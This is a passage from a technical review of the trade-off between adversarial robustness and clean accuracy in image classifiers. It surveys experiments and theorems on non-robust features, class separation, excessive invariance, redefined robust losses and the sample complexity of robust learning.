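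On CIFAR-10, only 16.2% of this network's answers matched the shifted labels that a network relying on visible content would have given. The pattern reversed when Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the alterations. Small changes rarely alter a robust network's decisions, so these alterations added little information about the target. The network trained on those pictures gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%.

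These results also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks that pick up the same non-robust features can apparently be fooled by the same alterations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

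The experiments establish that non-robust features can predict labels by themselves. The clean accuracy lost through robust training depends instead on how much these features add once a network already has the robust ones. The fall from 95.3% to 90.8% in the table fits the explanation, but other differences between adversarial and ordinary training, such as a harder optimisation problem, could also contribute to it.

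The same caution applies to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, an ordinary network averaged 88.6% accuracy across the classes, an adversarially trained network 76.1%, and a network trained only on non-robust features 59.2%. Guessing would give 11%. Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

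Non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust models outperform standard ones and attributes the difference to these features. Such gains offset part of the loss in clean accuracy, so the figure usually given is the net loss.

### Objections to the experiments

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to Ilyas and colleagues in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argued that the random-target experiment does not isolate non-robust features. An attack towards "cat" may also make a picture very slightly but recognisably more cat-like, and when the labels are otherwise random, even a faint clue is informative. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target pictures using ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10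 test set, compared with 6.8%, which is below chance, when trained on the next-class pictures. The 63.3% accuracy from the random-target experiment therefore overstates what non-robust features achieve alone, but Goh's objection does not undermine the 43.7% from the next-class experiment.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered another explanation, which is that the wrong labels carry information about the trained network that produced them, and a new network can partly reconstruct that network from them. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly and did not alter them. A new network trained on these pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set, so networks can evidently learn from wrong labels without adversarial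 alterations.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that a kind of copying takes place, but argue that the second network copies useful features, as they had proposed. If the alterations had involved only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing that helped on the test set.

An experiment in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) supports that reply but also limits the original claim. Nakkiran searched for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others trained separately on the same data. At a radius of 8/255, these alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For alterations made with standard PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

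Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of alteration. A network trained on the PGD pictures gave the correct label for 23.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for 40.4%. A network trained on pictures with the new alterations gave the correct label for 2.5% and the shifted label for 75.9%. The new adversarial examples contained almost nothing useful for classifying real pictures. They exploited errors specific to one network, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

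Bugs can arise even when the data have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated pictures that were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple classifier can tell black from white even when the pictures are very heavily altered. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, altering each pixel by 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

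Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argue that correcting bugs will not make a network robust as long as it also uses non-robust features. Removing a bug need not reduce clean accuracy, but removing a useful feature does unless other features supply the same information. None of these experiments measures how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from bugs and how much from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) again treats "adversarial bugs" as a separate category that the original theory does not cover.

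The definition of a non-robust feature also has weaknesses. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real data. Goh (2019) gives a related construction in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, adding a fragile but useless component to a robust and useful feature. The sum satisfies the definition, although its predictive part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition is too broad. They point out, however, that such sums cannot explain the next-class result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered pictures would associate the predictive part with the wrong label.

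Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features are useful more generally. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, both with labels and by self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled pictures. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained on the original pictures. With labels, the non-robust version retained 65% of the original accuracy and the robust version 88%. With a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures, the figures were 14% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning. But the clean accuracy that robust training reduces is usually that of a classifier trained with labels, and non-robust features do help such a classifier.

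### What robust classifiers learn instead

Adversarial training leads networks to drop non-robust features and depend on ones that people can more easily see. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes an explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions and the features interfere with one another. Non-robust features raise the adversarial loss whenever an attacker flips them, and they also seem to cause more interference than the features the network keeps, so dropping them reduces both.

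Some of the evidence about which features remain after adversarial training comes from gradients. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping. The plots look like noise for ordinary networks but follow edges and other recognisable parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

Tsipras and colleagues also attacked networks with much larger alterations than those allowed in training. On CIFAR-10, for example, they allowed alterations of length 4.7 after training with a limit of 0.314. Pictures altered to fool an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the originals. Those altered to fool a robust network took on visible features of another class, and many could pass for members of that class. Gradually blending an altered picture with its original gave a smooth series of plausible images, similar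 to the transitions that image-generating networks produce. They judged these results by eye and describe the work on gradients as exploratory.

This pattern is to be expected, because researchers choose perturbations that people ignore, and a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on other features. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a human preference about which features to use. On this view, that preference lowers clean accuracy wherever the data contain predictive patterns that people cannot see.

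Robust features can be useful for other purposes, such as neural style transfer, in which a program repaints one picture in the style of another by matching the internal responses of an image classifier. Reiichiro Nakano showed in another of the *Distill* responses that the method fails with ordinary ResNets but works with robust ones. Engstrom and colleagues then measured how much a small alteration could change each layer's output, and found that layers that changed less generally worked better for style transfer. In the robust ResNet even the last layer worked alone, while in two older networks only the early layers, which were also fairly robust, gave good results.

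Mouton and colleagues tested their medical classifiers on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar faults. On PathMNIST, accuracy on these images rose from 24.9% with ordinary training to 45.8% with adversarial training. On OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, it rose from 27.7% to 60.9%, although accuracy on clean images fell from 82.9% to 72.6%. The robust models did better on faulty images in four of the five collections. The faults were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues did not train any model on examples of them, which might have been an easier way to narrow the gap in accuracy between clean and faulty images.

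### A trade-off in linear transformers

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves a theorem that extends the argument to in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from examples without any change to its weights. The theorem covers a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model receives labelled examples of the task and a new input to classify. The attacker may alter only the new input, by adding a vector of length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

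Each task has two classes shaped like clouds of points, with opposite means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The tasks differ by a random rotation of the whole arrangement. Leaving the rotation aside, the classifier with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest robust accuracy both take a weighted sum of the inputs and report its sign. Their weights are

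$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and τ is zero when ε is zero and grows with ε. In a direction with variance λ, the clean classifier divides the mean by λ and the robust one divides it by λ + τ. Adding τ makes little difference where the variance is large, but it greatly reduces the weight on directions where the variance is small. Those directions are precise, and an attacker can easily exploit a classifier that gives them large weights. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar effect in their own analysis of two such classes, where robust training learned the correct means but treated precise directions as noisier than they were.

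Whether this lowers accuracy depends on $r$, the number of different variances among the directions in which the class means differ. Formally, $r$ is the dimension of the space spanned by $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \Sigma^2\mu$ and so on. If $r = 1$, every relevant direction has the same variance, and adding τ shrinks all the weights in the same proportion. The sign of the weighted sum does not change, so the same classifier is best for both clean accuracy and robustness. If $r \ge 2$ and ε is positive, the proportions change. Only $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and its positive multiples give the highest clean accuracy, so the most robust classifier has lower clean accuracy.

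For example, suppose the means are ±1.5 in a direction with variance 1 and ±0.2 in a direction with variance 0.01, which makes $r = 2$. The best clean classifier gives the second direction more than thirteen times the weight of the first and has a clean accuracy of 99.4%. An attacker who can move the input by up to 0.3 reduces its accuracy to 53.7%. The best robust classifier gives the second direction slightly less weight than the first. Its clean accuracy is 95.1% and its robust accuracy is 89.8%.

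Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep, adversarially trained linear transformer approaches the best possible robust accuracy as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. It still loses clean accuracy, even with unlimited tasks and examples. When ε is positive and $r$ is at least 2, ordinary training leaves robust accuracy a fixed amount below the best possible, no matter how much data is used.

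Kumano also trained standard non-linear transformers with six layers on two-way image classification and tested them on classes absent from training. The robustness gained from adversarial training carried over to these new classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet the loss of clean accuracy clearly did too. There, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. On another image dataset, Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the typical variation between runs.

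The theorem covers only tasks that share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ apart from rotation. It also assumes Gaussian classes, which always overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes on clean inputs. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example also overlap, on both the strong and the weak inputs.

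## When a classifier can be both robust and accurate

If two classes are far enough apart, a small change to an input cannot move it from one to the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of photographs are this far apart, and that the trade-off therefore comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

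The condition is that the data distribution is r-separated, meaning that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. An attacker whose radius ε is below $r$ then cannot change two inputs from different classes into the same input.

### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class version of ImageNet). For each picture, they found the nearest training picture with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. They then repeated the measurement with random labels. The table gives the smallest distances.

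| Collection | Usual ε | Training to training | Test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance exceeds $2\varepsilon$. SVHN comes closest to that limit, with a distance of 0.094 and a $2\varepsilon$ of 0.062. These figures exclude a few training pictures: three of 73,257 in SVHN, and three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two very noisy pictures in Restricted ImageNet.

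The last column weakens the evidence considerably, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 stay above $2\varepsilon$ even with random labels, when there are no real classes to separate. In a sample of 50,000, images with thousands of pixel values have few close neighbours, regardless of class. The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict, would pass the same test. In 50,000 draws from it with 10,000 weak inputs, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while the attack radius is only 0.06.

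Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not show that the classes are separated across the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs of examples from different classes are at least too rare to appear in the test sets, so high clean and robust accuracy should be possible there.

### A classifier built from distances

For separated classes, a short proof shows that a perfect classifier exists. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs that can occur in class $i$, and define

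$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}),$$

where the distance runs to the nearest member of the class. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest $f_i(x)$.

The triangle inequality implies that moving an input by a distance $t$ changes its distance to any class by at most $t$, so each $f_i$ changes by at most $t/r$. A function whose rate of change is bounded in this way near the data is called locally Lipschitz, and here the constant is $1/r$.

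Now take an input $x$ from class $y$. Its distance to its own class is zero, so $f_y(x) = 0$. Every other class is at least $2r$ away, so $f_j(x) \ge 2$ for $j \ne y$. An alteration δ smaller than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, which gives

$$f_y(x+\delta) < 1 < f_j(x+\delta).$$

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy at every radius below $r$ are both 100%. At exactly $r$, two classes can tie.

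The construction needs the complete sets $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$. With only a training set, the same rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new picture the label of the closest training picture and has no such guarantee.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose inputs are single numbers. One class is spread evenly between −3 and −1, the other between 1 and 3, and both are equally common. The gap between the classes is 2 wide, so $r = 1$.

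| ε | Best robust accuracy | Highest clean accuracy at that robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 87.5% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, any boundary between −0.5 and 0.5 is perfect on both counts.

With $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and the boundary at zero, the attacker can push every input between −1.5 and 1.5 across the boundary. These inputs make up a quarter of each class. Moving the boundary slightly to the right protects some inputs on the left but exposes equally many on the right. Robust accuracy is therefore 75% for every boundary between −0.5 and 0.5, and each of these boundaries classifies every unaltered input correctly.

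With $\varepsilon = 2.5$, an evenly matched defender can do no better than protect one class and give up the other. A boundary at 1.5 protects the left-hand class but mislabels unaltered right-hand inputs between 1 and 1.5, which lowers clean accuracy to 87.5%. Moving the boundary to 1 would restore 100% clean accuracy but reduce robust accuracy to 37.5%.

Perfect robustness becomes impossible once ε exceeds $r$, but clean accuracy need not fall until ε reaches $2r$. This holds for any classes at least $2r$ apart, in any number of dimensions. For any ε below $2r$, we can take the most robust classifier and correct its answer on every input that can occur without an attack, which makes clean accuracy 100%. Robust accuracy does not fall, because any corrected input an attacker can reach belongs to the class they started from, and so has the right label.

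Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studies where the most robust boundary lies in one dimension. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of the two classes, each weighted by how common the class is. If the region labelled 1 begins at $a$, and the densities are continuous at the two points involved, then

$$p_1(a+\varepsilon) = p_0(a-\varepsilon).$$

The inputs at $a+\varepsilon$ and $a-\varepsilon$ are the ones an attacker can only just push across the boundary at $a$. If inputs were denser at one of these points than at the other, shifting the boundary would protect more inputs than it exposed. When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the usual rule that the best boundary lies where the two classes are equally likely.

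Equally robust classifiers can differ in clean accuracy. In one of Frank's examples, a rare class makes up 10% of the data and fills the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, with the common class on both sides. At $\varepsilon = 1/8$, a classifier that gives every input the common label is wrong on 10% of inputs with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error. A classifier that recognises the rare class between −1/8 and 1/8 has the same robust error but only 5% clean error. Choosing a classifier by robust error alone can therefore reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness.

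### Whether the classes overlap once altered

The distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem is not r-separated, because its strong input is sometimes wrong and its weak inputs follow normal distributions, which are unbounded. Yang and colleagues also point out that the theorem needs an attacker strong enough to make one class's weak inputs look like the other's. The one-dimensional example had a similar condition, since clean accuracy began to fall once an altered member of one class could pass for an unaltered member of the other.

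The disagreement is therefore about the data and the attacker. Tsipras and colleagues assume that altered inputs from one class can land among genuine inputs from another, while Yang and colleagues assume that they cannot. A small overlap before the attack is little help in deciding which assumption holds, because even in the Tsipras problem the classes barely overlap until someone alters the inputs.

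In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) derive optimal robust classifiers for two and three overlapping, normally distributed classes. They find that the trade-off grows as the classes become more unequal in size.

A small case shows why. Let a common class (90% of the data) be normally distributed around −1 and a rare class around 1, both with standard deviation 1. Frank's condition puts the most robust boundary at

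$$a = \frac{\ln 9}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the boundary is at 1.10, clean accuracy is 93.0%, and the classifier recognises 46% of the rare class. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the boundary moves to 2.20. This move raises robust accuracy from 87.8% to 90.1%, but it lowers clean accuracy to 91.1%, and the classifier recognises only 12% of the unaltered rare inputs. If the classes were equally common, $\ln 9$ would become $\ln 1 = 0$, and the best boundary would be at zero with or without an attacker.

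### From existence to training

Even if photographs are separated, training has to find the right classifier from a limited number of examples. To check first that standard networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues included the test pictures in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy, and the results on MNIST and SVHN were nearly as high. But fitting pictures whose labels are known is much easier than classifying new ones.

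When the test pictures were kept out of training, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy on the training pictures, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test pictures. Yang and colleagues also estimated how steeply each network's output can change near a test picture. The estimate fell from 426 with ordinary training to 26 with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore produces smoother functions, in line with the proof, but the smoothness translates poorly into correct answers on new pictures.

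They tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points. These results are compatible with the claim that better training would remove the trade-off, but they are far from demonstrating it.

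The size of the network may also be an obstacle. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that a network with roughly $Nd$ parameters can robustly classify $N$ separated training examples with $d$ inputs each. But the number of parameters may have to grow exponentially with $d$ to achieve low robust error on new examples. This is true even when a flat boundary separates the two classes, which makes ordinary classification easy, and even when the attack radius is very small.

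If the data occupy a surface with only $k$ dimensions inside the larger space, the exponent depends on $k$ instead, which greatly reduces the required network size when $k$ is small. These worst-case results show that some separated data require enormous networks, but whether photographs do is unknown. The existence of a robust and accurate function therefore does not guarantee that a network of practical size can compute it.

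### Alterations that change the correct answer

If the permitted radius is large enough, altering an input may change its correct label, and a classifier that still gives the original label can be too robust. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for alterations within the radius that change the label a person would give but not the model's answer.

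Their experiments used MNIST, the only dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii. For each of 100 test digits, they took training digits from other classes and rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them to find one that closely matched the test digit. They then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the match, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. A second attack could change a few pixels by any amount. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to turn one digit into another. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

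Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, any amount | 55% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| All pixels, up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
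| All pixels, up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the digits that people had relabelled. At a perturbation limit of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The standard measures did not reveal this problem, because both networks had 99% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 92% robust accuracy.

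Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, no alteration of up to 0.4 per pixel can change its answer. On the automatic attacks at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct, but the guaranteed answer is wrong for many of these digits.

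A wide gap between the classes in a data set may be empty only because nobody collected the pictures that belong there, which complicates the argument from separation. The closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so the distance construction gives a classifier that is perfect on those digits at any radius up to about 0.37. Yet people relabelled about a quarter of the digits altered by 0.3. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, and the ambiguous shapes between a 3 and a 5 are mostly missing.

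The same gaps let a network learn features that are more robust than they should be. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage such features by rotating and shifting digits during adversarial training. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

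A smaller radius reduces the problem without solving it, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, then used random noise to change the photograph by the same pixel distance. The noise was invisible. A classifier should respond to the first change and ignore the second, but no single radius allows both. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself.

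The radii commonly used on photographs are much smaller than 0.3, so excessive invariance probably explains little of the clean accuracy lost at 8/255, although people misjudge some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures even at that radius. With text, changing a single word can alter the score an answer deserves.

### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the conflict comes from the loss that adversarial training minimises. Suppose 90% of people would call a picture $x$ a cat, and 60% would call a slightly altered picture $x'$ a cat. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities would be as accurate as possible. But the usual robust loss compares the model's output at $x'$ with the true probability at $x$, so it penalises the model for outputting 60% instead of 90%.

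Writing $p$ for the true probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the model's, the usual loss and their replacement are

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted alterations of $x$. The first loss pushes the model towards constant probabilities around each picture. The second is zero when the model reports the true probabilities everywhere, so the most accurate model is also the most robust.

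Nobody knows how the true probabilities vary around a photograph, so a developer cannot compute the second loss directly. Pang and colleagues get round this by replacing the KL divergence in both losses with a measure that obeys the triangle inequality. They then prove that

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C,$$

where $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the permitted range. Lowering the usual loss at first lowers the upper bound on the new one. Once the usual loss is below $C$, lowering it further raises the lower bound, and the model becomes smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional demonstration with $C$ at about 0.12, the new loss began to rise at roughly that point.

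Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with squared error and capped the loss. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy under adversarial training from 82.5% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 48.4% to 49.6%. With TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and altered pictures, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.8% and robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. Improving both at once supports their diagnosis, but a ResNet-18 reaches about 95% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so most of the gap remains. They attribute a remaining trade-off to limited training data.

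Their argument also assumes that the most likely label never changes within the permitted range. Pang and colleagues keep the usual test of robust accuracy, which needs no revision under that assumption. But the assumption excludes cases where an attack makes the other label more likely, the cases in which Tsipras and colleagues prove that robustness and accuracy conflict.

One could drop the assumption that the correct answer stays the same when an attacker changes the input. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does this by measuring robustness against a reference classifier, such as a person, and proves that if the reference is as accurate as possible, a classifier can minimise ordinary and adversarial risk at once. This removes the trade-off by changing what counts as an error. If an attacker disguises a spam message so that its features match those of honest mail, "honest" may be the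 right answer under the new definition, even though the owner of the inbox would still consider the message spam.

A less drastic option is to let the radius vary between inputs. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a classifier's answer to stay constant around an input only as far as the best ordinary classifier's answer does. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines its goal as the most robust classifier among those with the highest possible clean accuracy. Both approaches avoid a loss of clean accuracy by design but offer little protection near a decision boundary. They also depend on the best ordinary classifier, which has to be estimated from data.

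### How far the robust boundary moves

When classes meet without a gap, one can still ask how much the best boundary changes as the attacker grows stronger. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, answer this for two classes and classifiers of unlimited flexibility. They compare the region that the most robust classifier assigns to a class with the region that the best ordinary classifier assigns to it, and measure the largest distance by which either extends beyond the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

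$$C_1\varepsilon \ \text{ if the ordinary boundary is smooth,} \qquad C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if it has corners.}$$

The constants depend on the data, the number of dimensions $d$ and how the attacker's limit is measured. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which hardly shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases when $d$ is large.

Corners move further because robust training favours short boundaries. An attacker can push inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary across it, so each unit of boundary length adds an error roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Cutting off a corner to a depth $s$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $s$, which reduces this error by about $\varepsilon s$. It also mislabels a patch of area about $s^2$, where one class is more likely than the other by a margin of about $s$, which adds an error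 of about $s^3$. The two changes balance when $s$ is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The theorem bounds a distance and does not directly bound clean accuracy, but the loss of accuracy should be even smaller. The two classes are equally likely on the ordinary boundary and almost equally likely near it, so moving the boundary by a small distance $w$ reduces clean accuracy by an amount proportional to $w^2$. In the earlier example with a 90% class and a 10% class, an attack radius of 0.5 moved the boundary by 1.10 and reduced clean accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. A radius of 0.05 moves it by 0.06 and reduces clean accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

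Morris and colleagues assume that inputs occur everywhere, which rules out the empty gaps that Yang and colleagues' argument relies on. They also assume that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. A second theorem covers finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for a smooth boundary. With only ten input dimensions ($d = 10$) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{20}$ examples.

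If accuracy fell only because the ideal boundary shifted slightly, the theorem predicts that the first small increase in radius would barely reduce accuracy and later increases would reduce it progressively more. In Hou and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, the first increases instead reduced accuracy the most relative to their size. A radius of 1/255 may still be too large for the theorem's small-ε behaviour to appear. Or much of the measured loss may come from limited data and imperfect training, which the theorem for ideal classifiers leaves out.

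## Data, scale and training objectives

Part of the lost clean accuracy comes from the difficulty of learning a robust classifier, not from the classification task itself. More data, larger networks or a better training objective could recover that part.

### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose inputs follow

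$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu, \sigma^2 I).$$

The mean vector μ has $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The noise σ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, which can be much larger than the signal in any single coordinate.

One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get weights $w = yx$, and labels each new input by the sign of $w \cdot x$. Reaching 99% accuracy against an attacker who can change every coordinate by ε takes more. For radii up to 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues prove that the required number of examples $n$ satisfies

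$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

apart from very small radii, where one example still suffices. Below the lower limit, the expected robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is barely above 50%.

Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each with mean ±1, and $\sigma = 6$. A classifier built from one example typically has 99.7% clean accuracy, but an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ reduces its accuracy to about 28%. Averaging three examples raises robust accuracy to about 90%, and averaging ten raises it above 99.9%. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. This noise largely cancels across coordinates on an ordinary input, but an attacker can push every coordinate in the harmful direction and so exploit the noisy weights as fully as the correct ones.

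The lower limit comes from how well a learner can estimate μ from $n$ examples. If each coordinate of μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the learner's best estimate of it has a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. An attacker who shifts each class by this estimate makes the two classes look identical to anyone with only those examples. The largest of the $d$ shifts is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times the typical one, so the attack fits within ε when $n$ is below roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$. Setting $\sigma^2$ proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ gives the bound.

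How much extra data robustness requires depends on the type of input. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any attack that changes each one by less than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed for robustness. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy.

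This theorem explains low robust accuracy, but it does not show that clean accuracy has to fall. A construction in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) comes closer. For 1,000 training examples, it uses sixteen inputs that are each +1 or −1, and a seventeenth that is tiny. The label is an arbitrary function of the sixteen large inputs, and the tiny input has the same sign as the label. A classifier that uses only that sign has 100% clean accuracy. A robust classifier also exists, because a lookup table of all 65,536 combinations of the large inputs would always give the right label.

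But 1,000 examples reveal at most 1.5% of that list. Once an attacker sets the tiny input to zero, the learner can only guess the rest, and average robust accuracy stays below 51%. A learner that ignores the tiny input to be robust also falls to near chance on ordinary inputs. Here the non-robust feature substitutes for data, and enough examples would restore the clean accuracy lost by dropping it. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, though, because the label follows no pattern. Photographs surely have more structure. Prach and Lampert report that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

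### How correct examples can raise the error

Adversarial training adds altered pictures with their original labels to the training data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that these additions can raise the error on ordinary inputs even when the labels are correct.

Their example is a linear model with three coefficients and no noise. The true coefficients are $(1, 0, c)$, and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, which determines the third coefficient but not the other two. Many models fit this training point, and the learner chooses the one with the shortest coefficient vector, $(0, 0, c)$. If the input $(1, 1, 0)$ is added with its correct output, 1, the shortest vector that fits both points is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, c)$.

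The new example has halved the error in the first coefficient but created an error in the second. If the first two coordinates of ordinary inputs are uncorrelated and have mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the expected squared error changes from

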